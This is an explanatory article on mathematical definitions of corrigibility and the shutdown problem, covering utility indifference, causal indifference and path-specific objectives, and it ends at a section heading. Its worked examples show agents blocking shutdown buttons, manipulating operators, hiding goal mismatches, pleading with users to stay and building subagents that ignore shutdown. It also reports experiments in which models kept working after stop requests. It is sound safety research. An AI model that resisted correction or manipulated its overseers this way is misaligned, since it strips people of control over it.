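# Mathematical definitions of corrigibility and how they compare

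## What is corrigibility, and what is a formal definition of it for?

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by its overseers without manipulating them. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and its principal is the person or group whose corrections it should accept. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a first mathematical scheme for building such agents. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the informal description that most later work starts from. It also examined several ways of turning that description into mathematics and found none that met all of its requirements.

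Much of the mathematics since then deals with one kind of correction, switching the agent off. Soares and colleagues chose shutdown as a small model of the general problem and did not plan to install shutdown buttons on real machines. Simple programs are easy to switch off, but the problem becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the switch or talking its operators out of using it.

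### A chatbot that prolongs conversation

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) illustrates the problem with a highly competent future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it, but nobody can tell from the outside which kind a given user is. The chatbot can influence whether the user asks it to stop by shaping the conversation, and it can continue after being asked to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window. The user is in control only if the chatbot avoids improperly influencing whether they ask it to stop, and stops when they do.

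Influence of this kind already occurs in commercial products. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations with widely downloaded companion apps, ending each by saying goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with one of six emotional tactics, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something still untold. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, and the people who stayed did so more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment. An audit of replies cannot show whether the companies chose these tactics or training for engagement produced them, though this makes little difference to the person trying to leave.

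### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The theoretical worry rests on the idea of expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome. Suppose the chatbot's utility is the number of further minutes of conversation. If it keeps quiet, the user is as likely to leave as to stay, and will talk for ten more minutes if they stay, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. A tearful plea irritates the user, which shortens the remaining conversation to nine minutes if they stay, but it cuts the chance of leaving to one in ten, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A chatbot that maximises expected utility therefore makes the plea. It needs no fear of death to do so, because the plea increases the expected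 minutes of conversation.

Soares and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to almost any utility function, because an agent can usually achieve more of whatever it pursues by continuing to operate. The reasoning also applies to corrections short of shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises one utility function and learns that its programmers meant to install another. Changing to the intended function would score badly by its current one, so the agent has a reason to hide the mismatch from them, even though it understands what they intended.

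Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs more assumptions than its defenders usually state. Staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals overall, because those goals may include respecting people's preferences. The result then depends on how much weight each goal gets. In the chatbot example, a penalty equivalent to four minutes for pressuring someone who wants to leave reduces the value of the plea to 4.1, less than the 5 the chatbot gets by keeping quiet. But Soares and colleagues had considered penalties of roughly this kind and distrusted them. The penalty applies only to what the designers managed to define as pressure, so a capable maximiser still has a reason to look for forms of influence that the definition misses. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling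 element. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can specify respect for a user's wishes well enough that the agent never starts looking for loopholes.

Experiments on existing models address this only indirectly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop partway through records of AI agents doing programming tasks, and noted how seven current models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Some carried on after confirming the signature. The reasons they gave were often that the task came first or was nearly done, or that the request looked suspicious. On the first benchmark, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason.

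Thorstad reviews an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models kept solving mathematics problems past a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the effect in the three models they tested by explaining how to comply or why the request had been made. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore confusion about instructions. The results do not settle the theoretical argument, because none of these models maximises a known utility function and a model's stated reason for its behaviour may not be the real cause. They do show that a request to stop can fail for ordinary reasons, including a tendency to finish the task.

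### The four informal criteria

Soares and colleagues count an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four things that this includes at a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
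4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself and creates new subsystems, which means that any new agent it creates must be corrigible as well.

The chatbot that opens a new window breaks the first criterion, and the one that pleads breaks the second. The third criterion requires the chatbot to repair the stop button or tell the developers if the button no longer works. The fourth forbids it from handing the conversation to a copy of itself that has no stop button.

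Words such as "preferably" and "tends" don't specify, for example, how much time and money an agent should spend on keeping its off switch working. Soares and colleagues point out that "at all costs" is a bad answer, because an agent built on it might use large amounts of resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. Their restatement of the criteria for the shutdown case, as five requirements on a utility function, doesn't settle the question either.

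Authors also disagree about which behaviour corrigibility rules out. In 2024 work that Thorstad discusses, the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. But without the ban, an agent that gains from being shut down may deliberately do harm so that somebody presses the button.

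Corrigibility is always relative to a principal, so it is different from willingness to stop for anybody. In a further experiment, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid a request to stop inside files and query results that the agents read during a task. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the worst record on genuine requests in the same type of task, never stopped.

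### Policies, conditioning and intervention

Three further notions recur in the formal definitions. The first is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may observe. One policy for the chatbot is "make no plea, and stop on request", and another is "plead, and open a new window if the user still wants to leave". A policy covers even situations that never arise, so if no user has ever asked the chatbot to stop, its policy still fixes how it would respond.

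The other two notions are conditioning and intervention, which Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains with a lawn. A sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. Somebody who comes across healthy grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9. This is conditioning: one works out probabilities as if one had learned that an event occurred, so that its likely causes become more probable too. Somebody who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 0.5. This is intervention: one sets a variable to a value from outside and infers nothing about its usual causes. In symbols,

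P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) = 0.9, but P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5.

In the lawn example, an agent that controls the sprinkler can choose the policy "on" or the policy "off". If healthy grass has utility 1 and unhealthy grass 0, "on" has expected utility 0.9 and "off" has 0.1.

For shutdown, let H be the human's instruction, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and H = 1 lets the agent continue. S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have stopped. Suppose that half of the chatbot's conversations are dull, and that users ask it to stop in 80% of dull conversations and 20% of good ones. Conditioning on H = 0 makes it 80% likely that the conversation was dull. Under do(H = 0), the probability stays at 50%, because the request is set from outside and no longer depends on whether the conversation was dull. An agent that plans by conditioning on H = 1 therefore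 plans as though its conversations went better than they do, and Soares and colleagues traced one failure of Armstrong's scheme to this type of reasoning. Causal notation also suits the subject because, as Carey observes, calling a system controllable presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does.

### What a definition can be about

A definition of corrigibility may concern only the agent's behaviour, so that two chatbots with the same policy receive the same verdict even if they work differently inside. Carey and Everitt favour a definition of roughly this sort because it is easier to test. The tester does not need access to the system's internals or have to assume that it maximises a utility function.

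Other definitions concern incentives or preferences, meaning what the agent stands to gain by interfering. The second informal criterion is closer to this kind, since it forbids attempts to manipulate whether or not they succeed. A chatbot might search for an effective plea before every reply and never find one. Its conduct so far would be faultless, but Soares and colleagues would still reject it, because they consider it a mistake for a program to run a search that would harm people if it succeeded. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which also concerns incentives or preferences, describes a way to rewrite any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates.

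Incentives have their own drawback, because they can depend on how we choose to model the system. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, it can have an incentive to influence the future state of its surroundings. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the program and its effects are physically the same, but the effect on the surroundings is now a side effect that the agent has no incentive to produce.

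A definition can also describe the agent and the human together. For example, a chatbot that prints an honest warning when the conversation has stopped doing the user any good leaves the user in control only if the user reads it. Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, describes the agent's policy and its consequences, but it holds only relative to a particular human and interaction. The off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, also depends on both parties. Its agent accepts shutdown because it aims to serve the human's utility but is unsure what that is, and it may stop deferring if the human gives instructions less rationally. A proof about an agent and a particular human therefore does not necessarily hold for the same agent with a different user.

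### What a good definition has to do

Carey compares the search for a definition with earlier work on fairness in automated decisions. Some of the first specifications of fairness used only the statistics of the decisions. Later ones added a causal condition, for example that a person's race should not affect the outcome, and researchers could then design algorithms to satisfy them. A specification of controllability could guide design in the same way. Researchers could also use it to investigate whether controllable AI is possible at all, by analysing whether any agent could meet the specification in plausible environments.

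A definition of corrigibility must exclude bad agents. An agent that obeys every request and keeps its user well informed may still have made itself so indispensable that switching it off would be disastrous, and a definition that counts it as corrigible is inadequate. A definition must also admit useful agents. A chatbot that never says anything doesn't manipulate anyone or resist anything, but it is useless. An agent that meets the letter of a definition while being useless or harmful is a degenerate agent, and much of the argument over particular definitions consists of finding one. Usefulness is also a matter of degree, and Thorstad complains that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

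A definition should also avoid assuming that the designers already know what people value, since much of corrigibility's appeal is that it doesn't require this knowledge. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. Carey and Everitt concede that two of the three conditions in their definition refer to the human's true utility function, and that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it, with little need for instructions. Their definition can still be used to evaluate other methods, which is a more modest use than writing it into a program.

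Finally, somebody has to be able to check whether a real system meets the definition. This is hard because a definition describes a system's whole policy, while a test only samples it. Biyani and colleagues put 3,000 requests to each model on each set of tasks. Even if those trials were independent, zero failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for requests of that kind. Fable 5 had a failure rate of 0.0% on one of the benchmarks, but it failed to comply with 23% of requests on the same tasks when the experimenters removed the signature check.

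## Can an agent be made indifferent to its off switch?

The oldest formal scheme changes an agent's goal only enough to make it indifferent to whether its off switch works. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first sign that it is turning on people. This offers little protection, because a very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying out its plan, seizing the detonator would be extra work that gained it nothing and gave the plan one more way to fail. The AI might still turn on people, but it would probably leave the detonator working.

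Armstrong's scheme in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) changes the AI's utilities and leaves its beliefs alone. Designers might hope to get the same result by making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, but Armstrong objects that this condition is hard to define in basic terms, and that a false belief in a highly intelligent system could have unpredictable effects.

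The change works through a single random event X, for instance on the wire between the button and the explosives. If X = 1 the signal gets through, and if X = 0 it does not. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to that moment and call the group E. Let E₁ be the worlds in the group where X = 1 and E₀ those where X = 0, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the average utility in each, weighted by probability. Armstrong keeps the original utility u wherever X = 0. Where X = 1, a new utility v replaces it:

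v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as its average over E₀. Until X happens, the AI's decisions therefore don't depend on how likely the signal is to get through, and the designers can make it almost certain to get through. They don't need to understand u, because the formula only shifts it by the difference between two of its averages. X must stay uncertain until it happens, because if the AI could work out beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, the formula would average over no worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in chaotic surroundings.

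### The two-step model and its five requirements

Soares and colleagues built a small model of shutdown around this idea and asked for more than indifference. In the model the agent takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o that shows, perhaps among other things, whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂. There are two utility functions. The normal utility U_N is the programmers' first and possibly faulty attempt to state what they want, and the shutdown utility U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility function U that meets five requirements:

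1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to create other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by these five. They omit the informal criterion that an agent should tend to repair its safety measures.

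The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that the agent gets utility 10 from continuing and 2 from shutting down, and that the operator will press the button with probability 0.5 unless the agent blocks it. Leaving the button alone has expected utility 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while blocking it has 10. The agent therefore blocks the button, and would still do so if blocking it reduced its utility by any amount less than 4.

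Too large a reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed. If shutting down were worth 14, for example, leaving the button alone would bring 12 and guaranteeing a press would bring 14. Soares and colleagues prove in general that, for any action that sacrifices some normal utility to make a press less likely, a low enough shutdown reward makes the action worthwhile. A high enough reward does the same for any action that sacrifices some normal utility to make a press more likely.

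In the example the two incentives balance when shutting down is worth 10, which takes a payment of 8 on pressing:

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility without payment | Expected utility with a payment of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |
| Block it at no cost | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block it at a cost of 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A fixed payment works only as long as these numbers hold. If the agent wins a lottery and continuing becomes worth 30, a shutdown worth 10 is a loss again and blocking pays. If its prospects sink to 4, the same shutdown becomes attractive. The payment therefore has to follow the agent's expectations, and Soares and colleagues define

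U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o shows no press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o shows a press,

where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects after a₁, given that nobody presses the button. The definition is not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. Because f is the same whichever second action the agent takes, it cannot affect which one is best. One can therefore find the best second action from U_S alone and then calculate f.

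### Why changing the chance of a press gains nothing

Let q be the probability of a press after some first action. Write n for the normal utility the agent expects if there is no press, and s for the shutdown utility it expects if there is one. The payment is then n − s, and the expected utility of the first action is

(1 − q) × n + q × (s + n − s) = (1 − q) × n + q × n = n.

The probability q has dropped out. When the agent compares two first actions, it looks only at n, so an action that costs 0.1 of normal utility loses to one that costs nothing, whatever either does to the chance of a press. There is no price, however small, that the agent will pay merely to make a press less likely or more likely. (It can still inflate n, which is an average over the cases without a press, by arranging for presses to coincide with bad outcomes.)

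If blocking takes no effort, however, the agent has no reason to prefer either option, because both are worth 10 in the table. Armstrong's argument about the detonator depended on interference taking at least a little effort. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the choice of a precisely indifferent agent will often be undefined. A rule that the agent defers to the human whenever two options tie would settle the choice, but the agent would then defer whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, and there would be little point in building an autonomous agent.

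The same kind of compensation can cover corrections other than shutdown. When the programmers replace a utility function u with another, v, Armstrong's 2015 scheme subtracts the v that the agent expects to achieve after the change and adds the u it would have expected without the change. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a robot at a concert. The robot first works at the door, handing out wristbands that mark people as old enough to drink, and is penalized if a spot check finds a mistake. It later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. Half the visitors are under age, and staff check only one in a hundred. Giving everybody a wristband earns the robot 0.99 per visitor on average, and giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50. A compensatory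 reward when the robot moves to the bar cancels what it would gain there from the extra wristbands, so at the door it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

### The unrepaired button

The calculation that gives the agent no reason to block its shutdown button also gives it no reason to maintain the button. Suppose the button is broken, so nobody can shut the agent down, and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 9.9 if it repairs the button and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button broken. An uncompensated agent would be worse, because it would give up some utility to keep the button broken, but the operator can't switch off either agent.

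The compensated agent will even dismantle a working button if the parts are useful for something else. Armstrong acknowledged in 2015 that it might do so for raw materials, and concluded that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. Carey shows that a tiny incentive can be enough to make the agent avoid the button. In one of Carey's games, 5% of the possible cases combine a faulty utility function with circumstances in which the human loses 50 if the agent takes its preferred action. Once the agent reaches the point where the button works, it receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. If it would be slightly worse off avoiding that point, it goes there, and the human can stop it in time and come out ahead on average. But if it gains even slightly by avoiding that point, it stays away, and the human loses an average of 2.5 from the faulty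 cases alone, which is more than the other cases can make up for.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests building the button so that pressing or disabling it would take substantial physical resources that the agent would rather use for its task, such as making cars. This deals with sabotage that takes many resources, but some sabotage may take few. For example, one of the paper's buttons stops the agent unless a control centre keeps sending signed permission to continue, and an agent that obtained the private key could send the messages from a fake centre. The paper also suggests writing rules against damaging the button into the agent's reward, which brings back the penalties that Soares and colleagues distrusted.

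Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its corrective payment, so it has no reason to keep the payment in place. They propose subtracting slightly less than the full value the agent expects under its new goal, so that it keeps a small share of that value. This does not solve the repair problem in the shutdown example. The agent would spend 0.1 on a repair only if it kept more than a tenth of the shutdown utility of 2. A press would then be worth more than 10.2 to the agent and no press only 10, so it would have a reason to cause a press.

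Whether neglecting the button counts as a failure depends on the definition. Thorstad limits the shutdown problem to designing agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He treats repairing the button as a separate matter. An agent that finds its button broken and leaves it that way has not obviously tried to prevent a request, but the operator still cannot use the button to shut it down.

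### Agents that the agent creates

The trouble is more serious when the agent builds other agents. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software that will run the heavy machinery. It can write the software so that the machines come to a safe halt when somebody presses the button, or it can leave that out. Suppose the safe version costs 0.1 in normal utility, and that with the other version a press would leave the machines running, an outcome with shutdown utility −1,000:

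| Software | Normal utility if no press | Shutdown utility if pressed | Payment | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey shutdown | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores shutdown because the compensation term offsets all the damage and also includes the 0.1 saved in normal utility. The damage is offset because the formula subtracts the expected shutdown utility, and subtracting a large negative number adds a large positive one. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm. Arbital's encyclopedia article on the scheme, *Utility indifference*, draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

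An agent able to rewrite itself would also delete its shutdown routine if that saved any effort, because a larger compensating term in its utility function would offset the disaster that followed a press. In 2010 Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but warned that this was not guaranteed. Even preserving indifference would not ensure shutdown, since the agent with the construction project is perfectly indifferent to the button throughout and its machines keep running after a press.

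It is less clear how far this applies to Armstrong's own version. Soares and colleagues say that it avoids the failure but that its agent would still take bad gambles. Armstrong is more cautious in his 2015 paper. He lists the creation of agents without the value-updating part as one of the problems that a small tweak might resolve. He also accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain by its present values. He calls this a feature of the setup, since indifference requires it, but concedes that it may be undesirable.

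### Which requirements the scheme meets

Soares and colleagues proved that their compensated agent meets the first requirement. After the button is pressed, f is constant, so the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with utility U_S would. Whether it shuts down safely depends on U_S, which the model takes as given. They consider this assumption unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped operating the machinery at once, but dismantling everything it had started could keep parts of the agent running for days.

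The second and third requirements fail because the agent can gain utility by changing which outcomes coincide with a press, even though it never gives up utility just to change the probability of a press. Indifference to the button also leaves other motives for manipulating people. Carey and Everitt describe an agent whose normal utility is higher if it manipulates its operator. The agent does so and then obeys every instruction it receives, but the manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that they want. The human's expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 for switching the agent off. Carey and Everitt prove that indifference yields a weak form of their own definition, shutdown instructability, but only under assumptions that rule out cases like this.

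The machinery example shows that the fourth requirement fails. The fifth holds on one reading of "otherwise": before the observation the agent behaves like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it goes on maximising U_N. The same behaviour causes the failure on created agents, because an agent that is certain nobody will press the button has no use for machines that respond to a press and will not give up any normal utility to get them. Changing the formula for U would not help under this reading, which already fixes the agent's first action. Designing an agent that maintains its off switch requires specifying how much normal utility it should give up to do so, and the five requirements leave this unspecified.

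Indifference may also conflict with sensible choice more generally. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy two conditions at once. The first is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, and the second requires sane preferences between actions that make the event equally likely. Any robustly indifferent agent seems to need to meet the first condition, so the result is relevant to other indifference schemes as well as the compensation formula.

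## Should a definition condition, intervene or compare whole policies?

The compensation formula ranks the agent's first actions by the normal utility it expects "if nobody presses the button", a phrase with three readings that can lead to different verdicts on the same agent. On an evidential reading, the agent calculates its expectations as if it had learned that nobody pressed the button, which is conditioning. On a causal reading, it supposes that something external prevented the button from being pressed, which is intervention. On a policy-level reading, we fix what the agent would do in every situation and calculate how that policy fares with people who press the button and people who don't.

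### Conditioning on the press

The formula that Soares and colleagues examined uses conditioning, and they use a coin toss to show the problem this causes. The agent's normal utility is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, half the cases where the button isn't pressed are heads, so it expects 5. If it builds the arm, all of those cases are heads, so it expects 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which doesn't make heads more likely and only moves the bad outcomes into the cases where the agent receives compensation.

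Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the phrase David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Managing the news can be more harmful when people control the button. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that somebody presses the button. If its operators tend to press after something the agent counts as very good news, it has a reason to change that tendency.

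The fault can also appear in an agent that does not interfere with the button or the operators. In an invented example, an agent chooses between two pump designs. A failed pump is worth 0, and the operator presses the button exactly when the pump fails.

| Design | Chance that it works | Worth if it works | Value given no press | Value under do(no press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
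| Risky | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 6 |

If the agent conditions on nobody pressing the button, it infers that the pump worked. It then values each design at its full worth, 20 for the risky one and 10 for the safe one, and picks the risky one. If an outside intervention keeps the button from being pressed, the pump may still have failed. The risky design is then worth 0.3 × 20 = 6 and the safe one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent picks the safe one.

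Arbital's article on utility indifference shows that conditioning still fails when the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed, whatever it does. Suppose that this probability is 25% and that an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking the Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press, and these cases have a fixed weight of 75%. The agent therefore acts as if it had reduced the risk from 99% to 25%. It could give itself a 75% chance of winning a lottery in the same way.

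### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might cure this fault. Carey and Everitt give the name causal indifference to a scheme of this kind that they credit to Jessica Taylor. It chooses the policy π that maximises

E^π[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E^π[U_S | do(H = 0)].

As an algorithm, this has four steps:

1. Take a candidate policy.
2. Set the human's instruction to "continue", whatever the human would really have said, and work out the expected normal utility.
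3. Set the instruction to "shut down" and work out the expected shutdown utility.
4. Add the two results, repeat for every other policy, and choose the one with the highest total.

The agent can't change either setting, so it gains nothing by influencing what the human asks for, but it scores lower if it is unprepared for a shutdown. In the earlier construction example, software that halts the machines scores 9.9 + 2 = 11.9, while software that ignores the button scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. Causal indifference adds no bonus that grows with the damage, so the agent writes software that obeys.

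Whether the agent repairs a broken button depends on what H stands for. If H is a person's push on the button, a broken wire means the agent keeps running under do(H = 0), and it will repair the wire if the shutdown utility penalises running enough to justify the repair. If H is the signal that arrives in the agent's memory, the intervention delivers that signal even if the wire is broken, so the agent gains nothing by repairing it.

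Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable policy if the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough and two assumptions hold. The first is that some obedient policy exists. This is weaker than the assumption they need for the compensation formula, which is that obedience remains possible after every first action the agent might favour. The second is that the policies with the highest totals already leave the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless, which is much of what one would want to prove. In their example of an agent whose normal utility is higher if it manipulates its operator, causal indifference selects the same harmful policy as compensation does. Intervening on the request removes only the motives that depend on the request, and this agent's motive to manipulate does not.

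### What the agent fails to learn from a press

People usually press a button for a reason, and an agent that treats the press as an outside intervention ignores that reason. Suppose the agent with the safe pump can't see whether the pump has failed, but the operator can. Before shutting down, the agent can flush the pipes, which loses 1 unit of utility but prevents a loss of 8 if the pump has failed. A real press shows that the pump has failed, so flushing gains 8 − 1 = 7. Under do(press), the chance of failure stays at 0.1, so flushing prevents an expected loss of only 0.8, which is less than the 1 it loses. The causally indifferent agent therefore doesn't flush, and every real shutdown ends with 7 units less utility than it could have.

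One could have the agent intervene while it plans and condition once somebody has pressed the button. But the agent would then disagree with its later self. Before the press it expects the flush to lose 0.2, so it would give up anything less than that to delete the routine. A comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, an earlier 2016 post by Taylor, mentions a version that does react to signs of a coming shutdown, but reports that it is not reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would want to rewrite its own way of deciding.

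Another comment on that post illustrates the loss with a coin that the agent sees before it acts. Heads means somebody will press the button, and tails means nobody will. The agent can make either a paperclip, which counts only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which counts only if it isn't. It ought to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But a causally indifferent agent always makes whichever product is worth more, because it treats the button as set by something else and so doesn't use the coin to predict a press. For the same reason, it has no reason to start winding down when it sees an operator walking towards the button.

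Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes two worse consequences. The model replaces the intervention with a hidden three-sided die, X. With a tiny probability ε the die lands on a, and a mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility is

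U = q[X = a]U_N + (1 − q)[X = b]U_S,

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. Taylor sets q to one half. In the only cases that count, pushing the button makes no difference to it, so the agent has no reason to push it or guard it. Until the time for a press has passed, the agent pursues the average of the two goals, gathers resources and postpones important decisions. Afterwards it pursues whichever goal matches the button's position.

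Taylor calls the first problem "bad bets". The agent acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with whether anybody pushed it. It would therefore buy a ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if the button goes down without a push or stays up despite one. If people push with probability p, the agent gives this mismatch probability p when the die lands on a and 1 − p when it lands on b. These average to one half, so it values the ticket at 5. But the button nearly always works normally, so the agent nearly always loses its 4.

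The second problem concerns people who push the button, see that it has stuck, and try something else, such as bombs. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that people will push, and that the bombs that follow would reduce the agent's normal utility from 10 to 0. When the die lands on a, the agent expects a utility of 8. If it can manipulate people into giving up after a failed push, and doing so lowers its utility by 1, it expects 9, so it manipulates them. Telling people not to use bombs when the button sticks might remove this incentive, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic.

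Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring almost all of the actual probability. Taylor would prefer a form of indifference that doesn't use causal counterfactuals, but is unsure whether one exists. A comment on *Stop button towards a causal solution* raises a related worry about intervening on people's wish to press the button. An agent that cares only about wishes with "act-of-god-style" causes could lock the doors to its button when people want to press it for ordinary reasons. Under Carey and Everitt's definition of causal indifference, the agent has nothing to gain from either locking the doors before a push or leaving them open.

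### Ignoring one causal path

Causal indifference is a special case of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world that they call delicate, because designers find it hard to specify a reward for them and deliberate interference with them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent should pursue its objective without using the delicate part as a means. If Z is the delicate part and ā is some default action, the agent values an action a by the utility that would follow if it took a while Z developed as it would have done under ā:

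value of a = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The action can still affect utility through every other path. The agent has no incentive to control Z, because Z_ā is the same whichever action it considers. In the shutdown problem, the delicate part is the human's request, and the blocked path runs from the agent's first decision to that request.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that evaluates its actions as if the person stayed put takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, so it responds to changes in the delicate part without causing them.

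The agent's choice can depend on the default action, so the designers have to know which default is trustworthy. In the pump example, suppose that the two pumps fail independently and that the default is to build the safe one. The request is then whatever the operator would have decided about the safe pump. In the cases without a press, the safe pump is worth 10 and the risky one 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the agent builds the safe pump. It also flushes the pipes, since a press still coincides with the safe pump's failure. This default therefore avoids both the risky choice and the loss of information. But if the default is the risky pump, the cases without a press are those in which the risky pump would have worked. The risky pump is then worth 20 and the safe one only 9, so the agent builds the risky one.

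Designers also have to predict what would have happened under the trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, which designers can make in a simulation. They suggest simulating the trusted policy. Where that is impossible, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding that part at its present value. These two alternatives are easier to apply but can lose the connection between the button press and its causes.

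Removing an incentive to influence something does not remove the influence itself. When Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. A chatbot with no incentive to stop its user leaving might likewise keep them there by being absorbing. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world stable if influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm, and they admit that stability seems hard to prove.

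### When the operator reads the policy

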